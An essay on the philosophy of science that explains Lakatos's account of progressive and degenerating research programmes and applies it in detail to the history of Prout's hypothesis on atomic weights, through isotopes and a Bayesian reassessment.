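# Scientific research programmes that recovered after degeneration: Prout's hypothesis, heliocentrism, atomism and the wave theory of light

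## What it means for a research programme to degenerate and recover

In the philosophy of science, a research programme is a series of theories that share a set of central claims and a plan for developing them. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, gave the term this meaning. Scientists keep working on theories that clash with known facts, and some of these theories later become the best that science has. Lakatos wanted to explain this habit, which philosophers of his day had trouble explaining.

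Four episodes are usually used to illustrate how a research programme can degenerate and recover. William Prout, a physician, proposed in 1815 that every atom consists of hydrogen atoms, so that atomic weights should be whole numbers, but chemists spent much of the century measuring weights that were not. The idea that the earth goes round the sun had few supporters in the eighteen centuries between Aristarchus and Copernicus. In the 1890s some of Europe's leading scientists dismissed the theory that gases consist of moving molecules. The wave theory of light, which Christiaan Huygens worked out in the seventeenth century, had less support than Newton's particle theory until the nineteenth. Each idea won in the end, in some form. Anyone whose line of research is in trouble can therefore argue that a struggling programme deserves patience, because the experts of the day wrongly thought these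 theories were finished.

The argument is loose because "finished" might mean unpopular, contradicted by measurement, or sterile, and a theory can be any one of these without the others. Lakatos's definitions let us tell them apart. He gave them in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", which he wrote in 1968–9 and published in 1970. John Worrall and Gregory Currie reprinted the essay after his death in Lakatos's *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). Lakatos accepted the argument's conclusion up to a point. In a 1973 radio lecture, he said that there is nothing dishonest in sticking to a degenerating programme and trying to turn it round.

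### A planet off its course

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters will say in advance which observation would make them give it up. Lakatos's reply included an invented story about an astronomer working before Einstein. The astronomer uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered small planet, but finds the planet somewhere else. He keeps Newton's laws and supposes that a second, unseen planet is pulling the first off course. He works out its mass and orbit and applies for a grant to build a telescope big enough to find it. Three years later the telescope is ready, but there is no planet to see. He suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides it and asks for a satellite to detect the cloud, but the satellite finds none. He then suggests that a magnetic field upset the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. Either somebody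 then proposes another hypothesis or the episode is forgotten in old journals.

In Lakatos's terms, Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation are the hard core, the claims that the programme's supporters have agreed not to give up when a prediction fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out that these laws alone do not predict what will appear in the night sky. Astronomers must add the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies concerned, and the assumption that nothing else is interfering. These additions are auxiliary hypotheses, which form a protective belt around the core. When a planet turns up in the wrong place, it follows only that something in the core or the belt is false, not which part. Newtonians decided, as a matter of policy, to look for the error in the belt.

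That policy alone would be plain stubbornness. The positive heuristic gives it some sense. This is the programme's plan for which models to build next and how to handle the difficulties its supporters expect. A Newtonian who looks for a hidden body near a planet that strays from its predicted path is following the plan, since the hidden body's gravity would pull the planet off course. Lakatos traced the plan through Newton's own work. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. His third law of motion ruled that model out, because the planet must pull on the sun as well, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, at first without any forces between them. Next he replaced the points with solid balls, and on Lakatos's account the mathematics this required delayed his *Principia* by more than a decade. He went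 on to add spinning and wobbling balls, and then the pull of the planets on one another. Lakatos says Newton looked anxiously at the observations only at this late stage. He had known all along that his first models were false, and roughly how he would replace them, so a refutation of one would not have embarrassed him.

### Progress, degeneration and three ways to be ad hoc

Lakatos considers series of theories in which scientists make each theory by changing the auxiliary hypotheses of the last one to deal with some anomaly, and in which each theory keeps whatever its predecessor got right. He calls a series theoretically progressive if every new theory predicts some novel fact that its predecessor did not, and empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of these predictions. A series that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. A programme can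 therefore degenerate because its supporters stop predicting anything new and merely explain facts after other people have found them, or because they keep making bold predictions that fail.

Lakatos calls a fact novel if it was improbable, or even impossible, in the light of previous knowledge. His favourite example is the return of a comet, which Edmond Halley worked out from Newton's theory after observing a short stretch of its path. The comet came back after both men had died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that novelty also depends on comparison with rivals, so a programme gets no credit for predicting what a competitor or common opinion already led people to expect.

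Later in the same essay Lakatos loosened the requirement. Johann Balmer had found a formula for the lines in the hydrogen spectrum well before Niels Bohr derived it in 1913 from his model of the atom. Lakatos argued that Bohr had still predicted something new, that the differences in energy between the electron's orbits obey the formula, and he recommended counting a newly interpreted fact as a new fact. This standard is too generous to be much use in judging history, because every programme redescribes known facts in its own terms, so hardly any would ever degenerate.

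The definition also has to catch changes that save a theory cheaply, which scientists call ad hoc. Lakatos distinguished three kinds and numbered them.

- A change is ad hoc₁ if it adds no new predictions at all. His example is Galileo's idea that earthly objects naturally move in circles, which forbade nothing that Aristotle's physics and Copernicus's astronomy had not already forbidden.
- A change is ad hoc₂ if it adds new predictions and observation confirms none of them. The theory of radiation that Bohr, Kramers and Slater published in 1924 failed in every one of its new predictions.
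- A change is ad hoc₃ if it escapes the first two faults but has no place in the programme's plan. Max Planck's first formula for heat radiation, in 1900, worked, yet Planck himself thought it arbitrary.

The invented astronomer's case shows the difference between the three kinds of ad hoc hypothesis. If he had said only that some unknown influence moves the planet, his hypothesis would have been ad hoc₁. The dust cloud was not ad hoc₁, because a satellite could look for it, but it became ad hoc₂ when the satellite found nothing. It was never ad hoc₃, because looking for hidden matter is part of the Newtonian plan. The third kind is the hardest to identify, because we have to know the programme's plan to recognise it, and few scientists write their plan down.

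Lakatos required each new theory to predict something new, but he required observation to confirm such predictions only "intermittently". He was lenient because a programme may go through a long run of failed predictions before somebody finds the auxiliary hypothesis that explains them, and in hindsight the whole run then looks like progress. As a result, nobody in the middle of such a run can say for certain whether the programme is degenerating.

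Lakatos's own use of the planet story shows this, perhaps by accident. When he first tells it, nobody finds the planet, the cloud or the field. Some thirty pages later he cites the same story as an example of consistent theoretical progress and remarks that each prediction "is in the end verified", the three failures having been only apparent. The story as he first told it contains no such verification. He has given the same run of failures two endings, and the verdict on it changes with the ending. Both endings have occurred with real planets. Astronomers found Neptune after Adams and Leverrier had each worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Mercury's orbit also strayed from Newton's predictions, and by Lakatos's count astronomers took eighty-five years to go from accepting this as an anomaly to accepting it as evidence against Newton. They changed their minds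 because Einstein's theory explained the orbit better.

### Defeat and comeback

Mercury illustrates Lakatos's rule for when a research programme is defeated. On his account, neither degeneration nor any number of anomalies is a sufficient reason to eliminate a programme. A programme is superseded when a rival explains everything it had successfully explained and also predicts novel facts, some of which observation confirms. The rival must also keep doing this as it grows, a capacity Lakatos called heuristic power. Experiments are called crucial only after one programme has superseded the other, and historians may have to withdraw the label if the losing side finds a good explanation of the result within a few years.

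Ian Hacking read Lakatos as saying that nobody should ever drop a programme until a better one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this reading, because Lakatos seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism even though no progressive rival offered a theory of the same scope. The question matters in any field with only one serious programme, where having to wait for a rival could keep people working on a failure indefinitely.

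Whether a programme degenerates depends partly on its rivals. If a rival keeps predicting novel facts, each one is an anomaly that the programme's supporters must explain. If they can explain these facts only after they are known, their programme is by definition degenerating. This can happen even if nothing inside the programme has changed and its supporters are as able as before.

To make a comeback, a programme that has lost to a rival at its *n*th version needs any later version to predict more than the *n*th did, and observation has to confirm some of the additional predictions. Lakatos added that the war is lost if no comeback follows "after sustained effort", but he did not say how long the effort must last. Renewed popularity does not count as a comeback, and neither does a clever restatement of the winner's theory in the loser's language, which he dismissed as unscientific. The requirement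 is fairly weak, since the programme need not overtake its rival, and meeting it does not show that the programme's hard core is true. Lakatos thought that with enough ingenuity and some luck, scientists can defend any theory progressively for a long time, even a false one.

A young programme may start far behind an established one and take decades to predict anything new. Lakatos wanted scientists to shelter such a programme "for a while", provided that it would count as progressive if its rival did not exist. It has not degenerated, because it has no earlier success to decline from. People who argue for patience tend to mix the two situations, but evidence that young programmes can succeed late is weak support for persisting with one that once succeeded and then stopped making progress.

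### What to ask of each case

Lakatos's followers tested these ideas on episodes from the history of science in *Method and Appraisal in the Physical Sciences* (1976), whose subtitle gives its period as 1800–1905. Besides an essay by Lakatos on how to write the history of science, it has chapters on atomism and thermodynamics, Thomas Young and the supposed refutation of Newton's optics, oxygen and phlogiston, Einstein and Lorentz, and the rejection of Avogadro's hypotheses about gases. Two chapters have titles about why one programme replaced another, rather than why a programme revived. The opening of *Atomism versus thermodynamics* (published online in 2010) comes closer to the question of revival. It quotes Planck's contemporary complaint that attempts to elaborate the kinetic theory had led to no new physical results, which is very nearly Lakatos's definition of degeneration.

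An episode must meet several conditions to support the argument for patience, one of which is that it concerns the same programme throughout. The positive heuristic may change, and Lakatos thought that a "creative shift" in it could push a stalled programme forward, but the hard core must persist. Otherwise a later scientist has merely had a similar idea, and no programme has recovered. Lakatos is an unreliable guide here because his main text described how the development ought rationally to have gone, while his footnotes recorded what had happened. For example, he counted electron spin as part of Bohr's 1913 programme because it fitted the original outline, although he allowed that Bohr may not have thought of it at the time. Thomas Kuhn objected that no historian would include in a narrative a report that he knew to be false. Lakatos's method would let a historian place almost any two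 people who agreed on a slogan in the same programme.

The programme must also have been degenerating when people gave up on it, by the definition and on the evidence of the time. Being unfashionable is not enough, and neither is having anomalies, which Lakatos thought every programme has. He headed his own account of Prout "a research programme progressing in an ocean of anomalies". If he was right, Prout's hypothesis, the most famous of the recoveries, does not qualify.

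Recoveries also differ in cause. A programme may revive because its supporters kept working on it until a new version succeeded, or because someone in another field built an instrument or made a discovery that happened to settle the matter. Both make good stories about vindication, but the supporters' patience caused the recovery only in the first case.

Each episode also raises the question of who kept the programme alive and what resources that took. Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend and Alan Musgrave pressed Lakatos to say how long scientists may persist with a degenerating programme, but he declined to set a limit, so the consequences of persisting have to be judged from the episodes themselves. A chemist who reweighs chlorine in his own laboratory risks only his own time, whereas a programme that takes up most of a field's posts and money leaves little for other research. Deciding which of these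 an episode resembles requires counting the people who stayed with the programme and finding out what else they could have worked on.

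## Prout's hypothesis on atomic weights, 1815 to 1932

Nineteenth-century chemists could compare the weights of different atoms, though they could not weigh a single one. If 100 grams of silver always combine with 32.8 grams of chlorine, and every silver atom takes up one chlorine atom, then a chlorine atom weighs 0.328 times as much as a silver atom. Chemists combined many such ratios to give each element an atomic weight, the weight of its atom on a scale where hydrogen, the lightest, is about 1. They disagreed for decades about how many atoms of one element join with an atom of another, so their tables list oxygen sometimes as 8 and sometimes as 16.

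In 1815 William Prout published an anonymous paper in which the weights of the elements came out as whole multiples of hydrogen's. In a short correction the next year, he added that hydrogen might be the "first matter" of the ancients, from which everything else is made. *Elements and Atoms*, Le Moyne College's annotated edition of both papers, follows the historian William Brock in treating these as separate hypotheses. Chemists could test the multiples hypothesis with a balance. The protyle hypothesis, named from the Greek for first matter, concerns what atoms consist of, so it could survive even if the weights turned out not to be whole multiples. Much of the disagreement over whether Prout was vindicated comes from not distinguishing the two.

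### Where the whole numbers came from

Prout mostly reworked other people's measurements, and the reworking produced many of the whole numbers. He began with air, which he wrongly took to be a chemical compound of two nitrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. From that assumption he calculated that nitrogen is 0.9722 times as dense as air and oxygen 1.1111 times, whereas experimenters had measured 0.969 and 1.104.

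Hydrogen is so light that chemists found it very hard to weigh accurately, so Prout calculated its density from that of ammonia, a heavier gas that contains it. Three volumes of hydrogen and one of nitrogen combine to form two volumes of ammonia, whose density was known to be 0.5902. If hydrogen's density is *x*, then (3*x* + 0.9722) ÷ 2 = 0.5902, which makes *x* 0.0694. This was much more accurate than the 0.073 then in print. With this value, oxygen came out exactly 16 times as dense as hydrogen, and nitrogen exactly 14 times.

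The figure for chlorine required more adjustment. Experimenters had measured the density of hydrogen chloride as 1.278, but Prout supposed that this was too low in the same proportion as the old figures for oxygen and nitrogen. He raised it to 1.2845, subtracted the hydrogen and got a density of 2.5 for chlorine, exactly 36 times that of hydrogen.

Giunta's (2003) *Prout's hypothesis*, a set of exercises for chemistry students, compares the published densities with Prout's adjusted ones. Dividing the published densities by the published density of hydrogen gives 13.3 for nitrogen, 15.1 for oxygen and 34.0 for chlorine. Prout's adjustments moved chlorine by two units. According to the worked answers in Le Moyne College's *Prout's hypothesis*, the uncertainty in chlorine's density was about half the density of hydrogen, so the data could not show whether chlorine's density was a whole multiple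 of hydrogen's.

His values for the other elements have the same weakness. An error of one per cent in a single weighing would have put potassium anywhere from 39 to 41. For calcium he used the analysis that gave a whole number and left out one that did not. His table also lists other chemists' experimental values, including one for chlorine equivalent to 35.3 on the hydrogen scale, next to his own 36.

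### Forty-five years of weighing

Prout asked other chemists to verify or refute his conclusions. His friend Thomas Thomson, who edited the journal that had printed the paper, responded in 1825 with a book containing a large set of analyses that agreed with the hypothesis. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analytical chemist of the day, wrote that the kindest thing Thomson's contemporaries could do was to forget the book had appeared. Berzelius's own measurements had convinced him that no simple relation holds between atomic weights.

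Most British chemists at first accepted Prout's hypothesis, while chemists in Germany and France trusted Berzelius and doubted it. The Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City, describes the hypothesis as "generally suspect for nearly a century", which fits Germany and France but not Britain in the early years. British chemists began to doubt it in 1833, when Edward Turner, whom the British Association for the Advancement of Science had asked to investigate, concluded that it was not exact. Frederick Penny of Glasgow agreed in 1839.

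Prout's hypothesis had its best success in 1839 and 1840. Berzelius had put the atomic weight of carbon at about 12.2, but Jean-Baptiste Dumas, the most influential chemist in France, and his pupil Jean Servais Stas burned carbon in oxygen, weighed the product and found almost exactly 12, which was Prout's figure. Cosmovisions, an online encyclopaedia, credits the revival of the hypothesis partly to Dumas's authority, but the evidence was good too. Prout's figure had disagreed with the best available measurement for years, and a better measurement now agreed with it. Dumas's later experiments on the composition of water also agreed with Prout. But not every element behaved like carbon, so Lakatos's description of the case needs correction.

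Jean Charles de Marignac, a careful analyst in Geneva, remeasured chlorine in 1842 and 1843 and found an atomic weight very close to 35.5. He thought the weights of silver, potassium, bromine, iodine and nitrogen were still close enough to whole numbers, given the difficulty of the work, and he suggested keeping Prout's law with a unit half the weight of hydrogen. At the end of 1857 Dumas went further and allowed weights to be multiples of 1, of a half or of a quarter. He made this change before Stas published his work in 1860, though Cosmovisions places it afterwards.

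Stas had meanwhile spent years of his spare time on the question. He started out almost certain that Prout was right. He made the same substances in several ways, purified them by different procedures and worked out each weight from several compounds. In 1860 he announced that Prout's law was an illusion, even with Dumas's modifications. Marignac's commentary of the same year contains the figures, which take oxygen as 8. The table lists them beside Prout's numbers from 1815.

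| Element | Prout, 1815 | Prout's supporters, 1860 | Marignac, 1843 | Stas, 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 108 | 108 | 107.921 | 107.943 |
| Chlorine | 36 | 35.5 | 35.456 | 35.46 |
| Potassium | 40 | 39 | 39.115 | 39.13 |
| Sodium | 24 | 23 | | 23.05 |
| Nitrogen | 14 | 14 | 14.02 | 14.04 |
| Sulphur | 16 | 16 | | 16.037 |
| Lead | 104 | 103.5 | | 103.453 |

For four of these seven elements, Prout's supporters had dropped his number and adopted one closer to the measurements. Carbon was the exception, because its measured weight had moved closer to Prout's number.

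Stas's results were very consistent. He found that 100 parts of silver correspond to between 69.099 and 69.107 parts of potassium chloride, while Prout's hypothesis required 68.981. The gap between his results and the required value is about fifteen times the spread of the results. In the other eleven series, the gap is at least about twice the spread, even though the calculation allows chlorine and lead half-unit atomic weights.

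### Marignac's reply

In *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights by J. S. Stas*, Marignac accepted Stas's experiments but disputed his conclusion. He said that imperfect methods might still explain the differences between Stas's results and Prout's law. Lakatos quotes this passage, which is genuine, and presents Marignac as the model of a scientist who stays committed to a research programme.

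Stas had repeated his weighings many times, but repetition cannot reveal an error that affects every sample of a compound in the same way. Marignac suspected that some compounds always contain a slight excess of one ingredient. He had found that concentrated sulphuric acid becomes stable only when it holds about one per cent of extra water, and he wondered whether silver nitrate might behave similarly on a smaller scale. He therefore wanted weights from entirely different compounds. Two routes in Stas's work gave 107.943 and 107.924 for silver, and Marignac's own analysis of silver salts of organic acids had given 107.968. These figures differ by up to 0.044 and fall short of 108 by between 0.03 and 0.08, so it was reasonable to suspect the methods used for silver.

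Just before this, in a passage Lakatos leaves out, Marignac noted that his own results of 1843, obtained with much less care, were almost the same as Stas's and on average no further from Prout's numbers. He inferred that repeating the work with still better methods would bring the results no closer to Prout's law. According to Lakatos, the programme's plan was to overthrow the accepted methods of purification so that the weights would agree with Prout's law, but Marignac, its most capable defender, predicted in 1860 that this would not work.

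Marignac also kept his belief because the nine values he took from Stas's work lie on average only 0.056 from the nearest whole or half number, which he thought too close to be an accident. If the weights fell at random, the average distance would be 0.125, and the chance that seven elements would lie this close is roughly one in two hundred. That overstates the case, because Stas had chosen the elements partly because chemists already thought they obeyed the law, and Prout's supporters had adopted half units after seeing chlorine's weight. Still, there was a pattern, and Stas's view that the elements are unrelated gave no reason to expect one. Marignac compared Prout's law with the gas laws, which physicists kept as the normal rule from which real gases deviate, even though precise measurement had shown them to be slightly wrong.

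He also guessed at an explanation for the deviation: whatever bound the primordial atoms into groups might also affect their weight, so that a group would not weigh exactly as much as the sum of its parts. He wrote that he attached no importance to this guess except to show that an explanation was possible.

### Was the smaller unit an ad hoc retreat?

Halving the unit left the hypothesis with something to predict, though less than before. If chemists can fix a weight to within 0.02, a weight unrelated to Prout's law will fall close enough to a whole number 4 per cent of the time, to a multiple of a half 8 per cent of the time, and to a multiple of a quarter 16 per cent of the time. Each reduction in the unit made agreement more likely by chance, but a weight could still disagree. Stas's figure for potassium, 39.13, is almost exactly midway between 39 and 39.25, about as far from a multiple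 of a quarter as a weight can be.

The fractional units were ad hoc in Lakatos's second sense, because they led to new predictions that failed. They were also ad hoc in his third sense, because they departed from the programme's plan. A chemist following that plan would have treated 35.5 as a sign of impure chlorine or a bad method, but Marignac and Dumas accepted the measurement and changed the theory to match. The change also gave up half of Prout's idea, because hydrogen cannot be the first matter if weights come in quarters of a hydrogen atom.

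Marignac and Dumas had good grounds for accepting the measurement of chlorine's atomic weight, which is about 35.5, and they reported that value rather than rounding it to 36. The half unit in lead's weight came only from the choice of scale. When oxygen is taken as 16, lead's weight doubles to about 207.

Marignac took the final step at the end of his reply, where he wrote that the unity of matter does not depend on the size of the unit, which could be a hundredth or a thousandth of a hydrogen atom. He credited this point to the chemist who had raised these questions, presumably Dumas. In this form the protyle hypothesis predicts nothing about weights, so no weighing could contradict it, and it is ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense as well.

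### Fifty years without a confirmed prediction

After 1860 few chemists worked on the hypothesis, though quite a few still thought it contained some truth. The historian John Theodore Merz (1906), looking back over the century, described it as "repeatedly abandoned and revived" and thought the accurate measurements had made it hardly possible to maintain.

William Crookes, an English chemist and physicist, made the most serious attempt to revive Prout's programme. In 1886 he suggested that an atomic weight might be only an average. When chemists say that calcium weighs 40, he proposed, they may mean that most calcium atoms weigh 40 while a few weigh 39 or 41. Physicists now hold nearly the same view. The idea was testable, because Crookes thought that patient chemical fractionation, which separates a substance by repeatedly dissolving and precipitating part of it, would sort the lighter atoms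 from the heavier. He believed he had begun to do this with the rare earths, but the differences he saw came from traces of other elements. By Lakatos's standard, Crookes's version was progressive in theory but failed in practice, so Lakatos leaves it out of his reconstructed history.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had already pointed to a better test. In 1871 he argued that hydrogen cannot contain molecules of two different weights, because methods such as diffusion, in which lighter molecules pass through a porous wall slightly faster, had never separated it into two kinds. Maxwell was wrong about hydrogen, since Harold Urey found a heavy form of it in 1931, but a supporter of Prout could have tried the same method on chlorine. If 99 per cent of a sample of hydrogen chloride escapes through a porous wall, the atomic weight of the chlorine left behind should, in the ideal case, be about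 0.05 higher than usual. That is about five times the spread in Stas's results for silver chloride. William Harkins in Chicago changed the atomic weight of chlorine by diffusing hydrogen chloride in 1920 and 1921. Nobody seems to have thought of this in the 1870s, when Prout's supporters were looking for better chemical purification.

In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated the probability that the best-known atomic weights would lie so near to whole numbers by chance, which Marignac had judged only by intuition. He put it at no more than one in a thousand. This was a strong reason to believe that some modified form of Prout's law was true, but chemists had known about the pattern since 1815, and Strutt's calculation did not show them what to do next. In *The atomic weight of chlorine*, Dixon and Edgar (1906) burned chlorine directly in hydrogen to find its weight again, and they began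 by apologising for remeasuring something that Stas had determined with such "magnificent accuracy".

The programme was therefore degenerating between 1860 and 1910 by Lakatos's definition. It produced no confirmed new prediction in that period, and the one bold prediction its supporters made failed. Meanwhile Dmitri Mendeleev, who rejected Prout's hypothesis, arranged the same atomic weights into the periodic table and correctly predicted undiscovered elements, so in the 1870s his approach was a better way to make discoveries.

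None of this defeated the hypothesis in Lakatos's sense, because neither a rival nor the periodic table explained why so many weights are nearly whole. It was reasonable for Strutt to believe there was some truth in the hypothesis, and for a young chemist to decline to work on it.

### Isotopes

Research on radioactivity led to the explanation for fractional atomic weights. By about 1910 Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Ernest Rutherford on radioactive decay, was finding pairs of radioactive substances that had different atomic weights and decay rates but that no chemical process could separate. In 1913 he called such substances isotopes, because they occupy the same place in the periodic table.

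By then, Soddy and others had worked out how radioactive decay moves an atom through the periodic table. An atom that emits an alpha particle loses about 4 units of weight and moves back two places, and an atom that emits a beta particle moves forward one place and keeps almost all its weight. An atom that emits one alpha particle and two beta particles therefore returns to its original place about 4 units lighter.

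The rules implied, surprisingly, that lead from different minerals should have different atomic weights. Uranium, with an atomic weight of 238, turns into lead after losing eight alpha particles of weight 4, so the lead it leaves should weigh 238 − 32 = 206. Thorium, at 232, loses six and should leave lead of 208. From 1914 chemists tested this by measuring the atomic weights of lead samples. Ordinary lead weighs 207.2, lead from uranium minerals came out as low as about 206.1, and lead from thorium minerals came out as high as about 207.9.

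Theodore Richards at Harvard and the other chemists who confirmed this used refined versions of the methods Stas had made famous. Soddy later said that the results of the great nineteenth-century analysts were of as little interest as the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some partly empty. His remark was unkind and not quite accurate, because confirming his own theory depended on the same kind of weighing.

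In 1919 Francis Aston at Cambridge measured chlorine with the mass spectrograph, an instrument he had built that uses electric and magnetic fields to deflect charged atoms by amounts that depend on their mass. Chlorine gave two marks, at 35 and 37, and none at 35.5. About three quarters of chlorine atoms are the lighter kind, so the average is 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. Aston also found that the weights of other isotopes were very close to whole numbers on a scale where oxygen is 16.

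### Lakatos's version of the story

Lakatos uses Prout's hypothesis to argue that a conflict between a theory and an observation is really a conflict between two theories. He restates the hypothesis as the claim that the atomic weight of every pure element is a multiple of hydrogen's. Stas's claim that chlorine is a pure element with an atomic weight of 35.5 contradicts this, but it relies on a theory of purification. A chemist who puts a gas through, say, seventeen purifying procedures can report that what remains is pure chlorine only by assuming that those procedures leave a single pure element. A supporter of Prout may therefore challenge the theory of purification instead of abandoning the hypothesis. Lakatos's rule for resolving the conflict is to try replacing either theory, or both, and keep the combination that adds the most confirmed content.

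This analysis locates the error correctly, since chlorine that has passed every chemical test of purity is still a mixture of isotopes. But Lakatos's rule supports Prout only after 1913. It does not favour either side in 1860, because neither had a replacement theory with additional confirmed content.

Lakatos's historical claims are weaker. His main text says that Prout knew very well that anomalies abounded and blamed them on impure substances. In a footnote he admits that this is a reconstruction, and that Prout denied there were any anomalies and gave chlorine's atomic weight as exactly 36. Lakatos also claims that Prout's theory defeated the accepted theories of purification one after another. The case of carbon supports this, but those of chlorine, potassium, sodium and lead do not, and Marignac's comparison of his own results with Stas's is direct evidence against it.

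Lakatos concludes that "there never was any rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme". If eliminating a programme means declaring it defeated, he is right by his own rule, because no rival had superseded it. He also says that the progress of science suffered because philosophers had taught chemists to drop refuted theories. He thinks that hitches in such a programme make many scientists turn to easier successes, and that historians need "mob-psychology" to explain this shift. Stas does not fit this description. He began as a believer and changed his mind because of his own measurements, the most careful of the century.

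More loyalty to the programme would also probably not have helped. Its method was to purify chlorine further by chemical means, which could not have separated chlorine-35 from chlorine-37 with the techniques then available. Lakatos concedes that the decisive step was "only a side-result of progress in a different, indeed, distant research programme", and that Prout's supporters never dreamt of building centrifuges. Soddy was trying to understand radioactive decay, and would have found isotopes even if every chemist had forgotten Prout's hypothesis in 1861.

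Keeping Prout's hypothesis alive, to the extent that anyone did, took few resources. It required no large institution, and other chemists needed accurate atomic weights whatever they thought of the hypothesis. For decades they used the weights that Stas obtained while refuting it. One can therefore accept that Marignac and Crookes did no harm by persisting without accepting that their persistence produced the recovery.

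### A defence by probabilities

Some philosophers have defended Prout's supporters without appealing to later discoveries. They treat a scientist's confidence in a theory as a probability and use Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate what the scientist should believe after a result that seems to conflict with the theory. This approach addresses Duhem's problem, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that an experiment tests several hypotheses together. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, describes the aim as working out how belief in each hypothesis should change when only the combination can be compared with the evidence.

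Jon Dorling's first example, in a 1979 paper, was the Moon's observed acceleration, which disagreed with Newton's theory combined with the assumption that tidal friction is negligible. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter sceptical of the Bayesian approach, goes through his figures. He initially gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. After he took the observation into account, these fell to 0.8976 and 0.003. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied the same method to Prout's hypothesis in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989).

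They too began with a probability of 0.9 for the theory, here Prout's hypothesis, and 0.6 for the other assumption, here that the chemists' samples and methods were good enough to give an exact weight (the purity assumption). The evidence was an early atomic weight for chlorine of 35.83. Updating also requires the probability of that result in each situation.

- If Prout and the purity assumption are both right, the result is impossible, so its probability is 0.
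- If Prout is right and the purity assumption is wrong, its probability is 0.02.
- If Prout is wrong, its probability is 0.01, whether or not the purity assumption holds.

These values reproduce Howson and Urbach's results, and any others in the same two-to-one ratio would do so too. Multiplying the probabilities for each situation gives the following:

- Prout right, purity wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.0072
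- Prout wrong, purity right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.0006
- both wrong: 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0004

The total probability of the evidence is 0.0082. The probability of Prout's hypothesis is now 0.0072 ÷ 0.0082, or 0.88, so it has fallen only slightly. The probability of the purity assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.0006 ÷ 0.0082, or 0.07. Howson and Urbach concluded that it was rational for Prout and Thomson to blame the measurements. They also tried a starting probability of 0.7 for Prout's hypothesis, found that it was still more likely true than false, and regarded the result as robust.

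They varied the wrong number, since the result depends far more on how much a chemist trusts the measurements, as the last two rows show.

| Prout before | Purity before | Prout after | Purity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

The chlorine result multiplies a chemist's odds on Prout's hypothesis by 2 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chemist's prior confidence in the purity assumption. The odds fall by a fifth if *p* is 0.6 and by nine tenths if it is 0.95. If *p* is below 0.5, the odds rise, even though the measured weight contradicts the hypothesis.

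A probability of 0.6 that the measurements were sound may be fair for 1815, when densities were as uncertain as Prout's. By 1860 it was much too low. Stas had prepared his substances in several ways, and his atomic weight for chlorine agreed with Marignac's to within 0.004. A chemist who still put the probability at 0.6 would have had to distrust most of quantitative chemistry.

The evidence had also become worse for Prout. A weight of 35.83 could be a poor measurement of 36, so it makes sense to treat that result as twice as probable if Prout is right and the measurement is bad as it would be if there were no whole-number law. A weight of 35.46 is almost as far from a whole number as it could be. If the two explanations make that result equally probable, starting values of 0.9 for Prout's hypothesis and 0.6 for the reliability of the measurements reduce the probability of the hypothesis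 to 0.78. Raising the second value to 0.95 reduces it to 0.31.

*The Duhem Problem* also challenges the other input. Chemists on the Continent never gave Prout's hypothesis a probability anywhere near 0.9. The evidence for it came from the same sort of measurements that his defenders wanted to discount for chlorine, and methods good enough to suggest the law were good enough to count against it. The adjustments in the 1815 paper strengthen this objection, since the data of the time could hardly have justified great confidence for or against the hypothesis.

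Howson and Urbach's calculation counts against the purity assumption, which has two possible meanings. If it means that the chemists weighed chlorine accurately, it was true, because Stas's 35.46 agrees with the modern value of 35.45 to within 0.03 per cent. The calculation would then have led a chemist to reject a sound measurement and keep a law that does not hold for chlorine. If it means that chemically pure chlorine contains only one kind of atom, it was false, but hardly anyone before Crookes had this in mind. The calculation seems to vindicate Prout's supporters only if one reads the later discovery of isotopes back into the assumption they doubted.

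Dorling wrote that his 1979 paper was meant to attack the relaxed attitude to refutation that he found in Lakatos. He also wrote that ignoring a failed prediction is justified only if the theory starts with a probability well above a half and no plausible rival readily explains the result. Prout's hypothesis might have met the first condition in Britain in the 1820s, but it is difficult to argue that it did anywhere after Stas's measurements.

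### What turned out to be true

Lakatos writes that Prout's theory eventually prevailed over Stas's refutation. The multiples hypothesis is still false for the elements that chemists weigh, since the atomic weight of chlorine is 35.45. Lakatos's restatement, which concerns only pure elements, is more accurate but also false. On the modern scale a hydrogen atom weighs 1.008 and a chlorine-35 atom weighs 34.97, or 34.7 times as much. Aston got whole numbers because he took oxygen as the standard and treated hydrogen as the exception. If hydrogen were set at exactly 1, oxygen would be 15.87 and carbon 11.92, and most of the near-whole values that impressed Marignac and Strutt would disappear.

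Stas had already suspected in 1860 that hydrogen was slightly heavier than the tables listed, because his weights for ammonium and nitrogen, which differ by four hydrogen atoms, were 4.02 apart. If so, he wrote, the basis of Prout's law was unfounded. Marignac replied that Stas was putting too much trust in his figures, but Stas was right about hydrogen.

Physicists now explain the discrepancy by binding energy. Particles give off energy when they join to form a nucleus, and by Einstein's relation between energy and mass, the nucleus is lighter than the separate particles. Thirty-five hydrogen atoms weigh 35.27 units, about 0.3 more than a chlorine-35 atom. Marignac guessed correctly that a group might not weigh the same as the sum of its parts, but he could not say how large the difference should be or propose a way to look for it.

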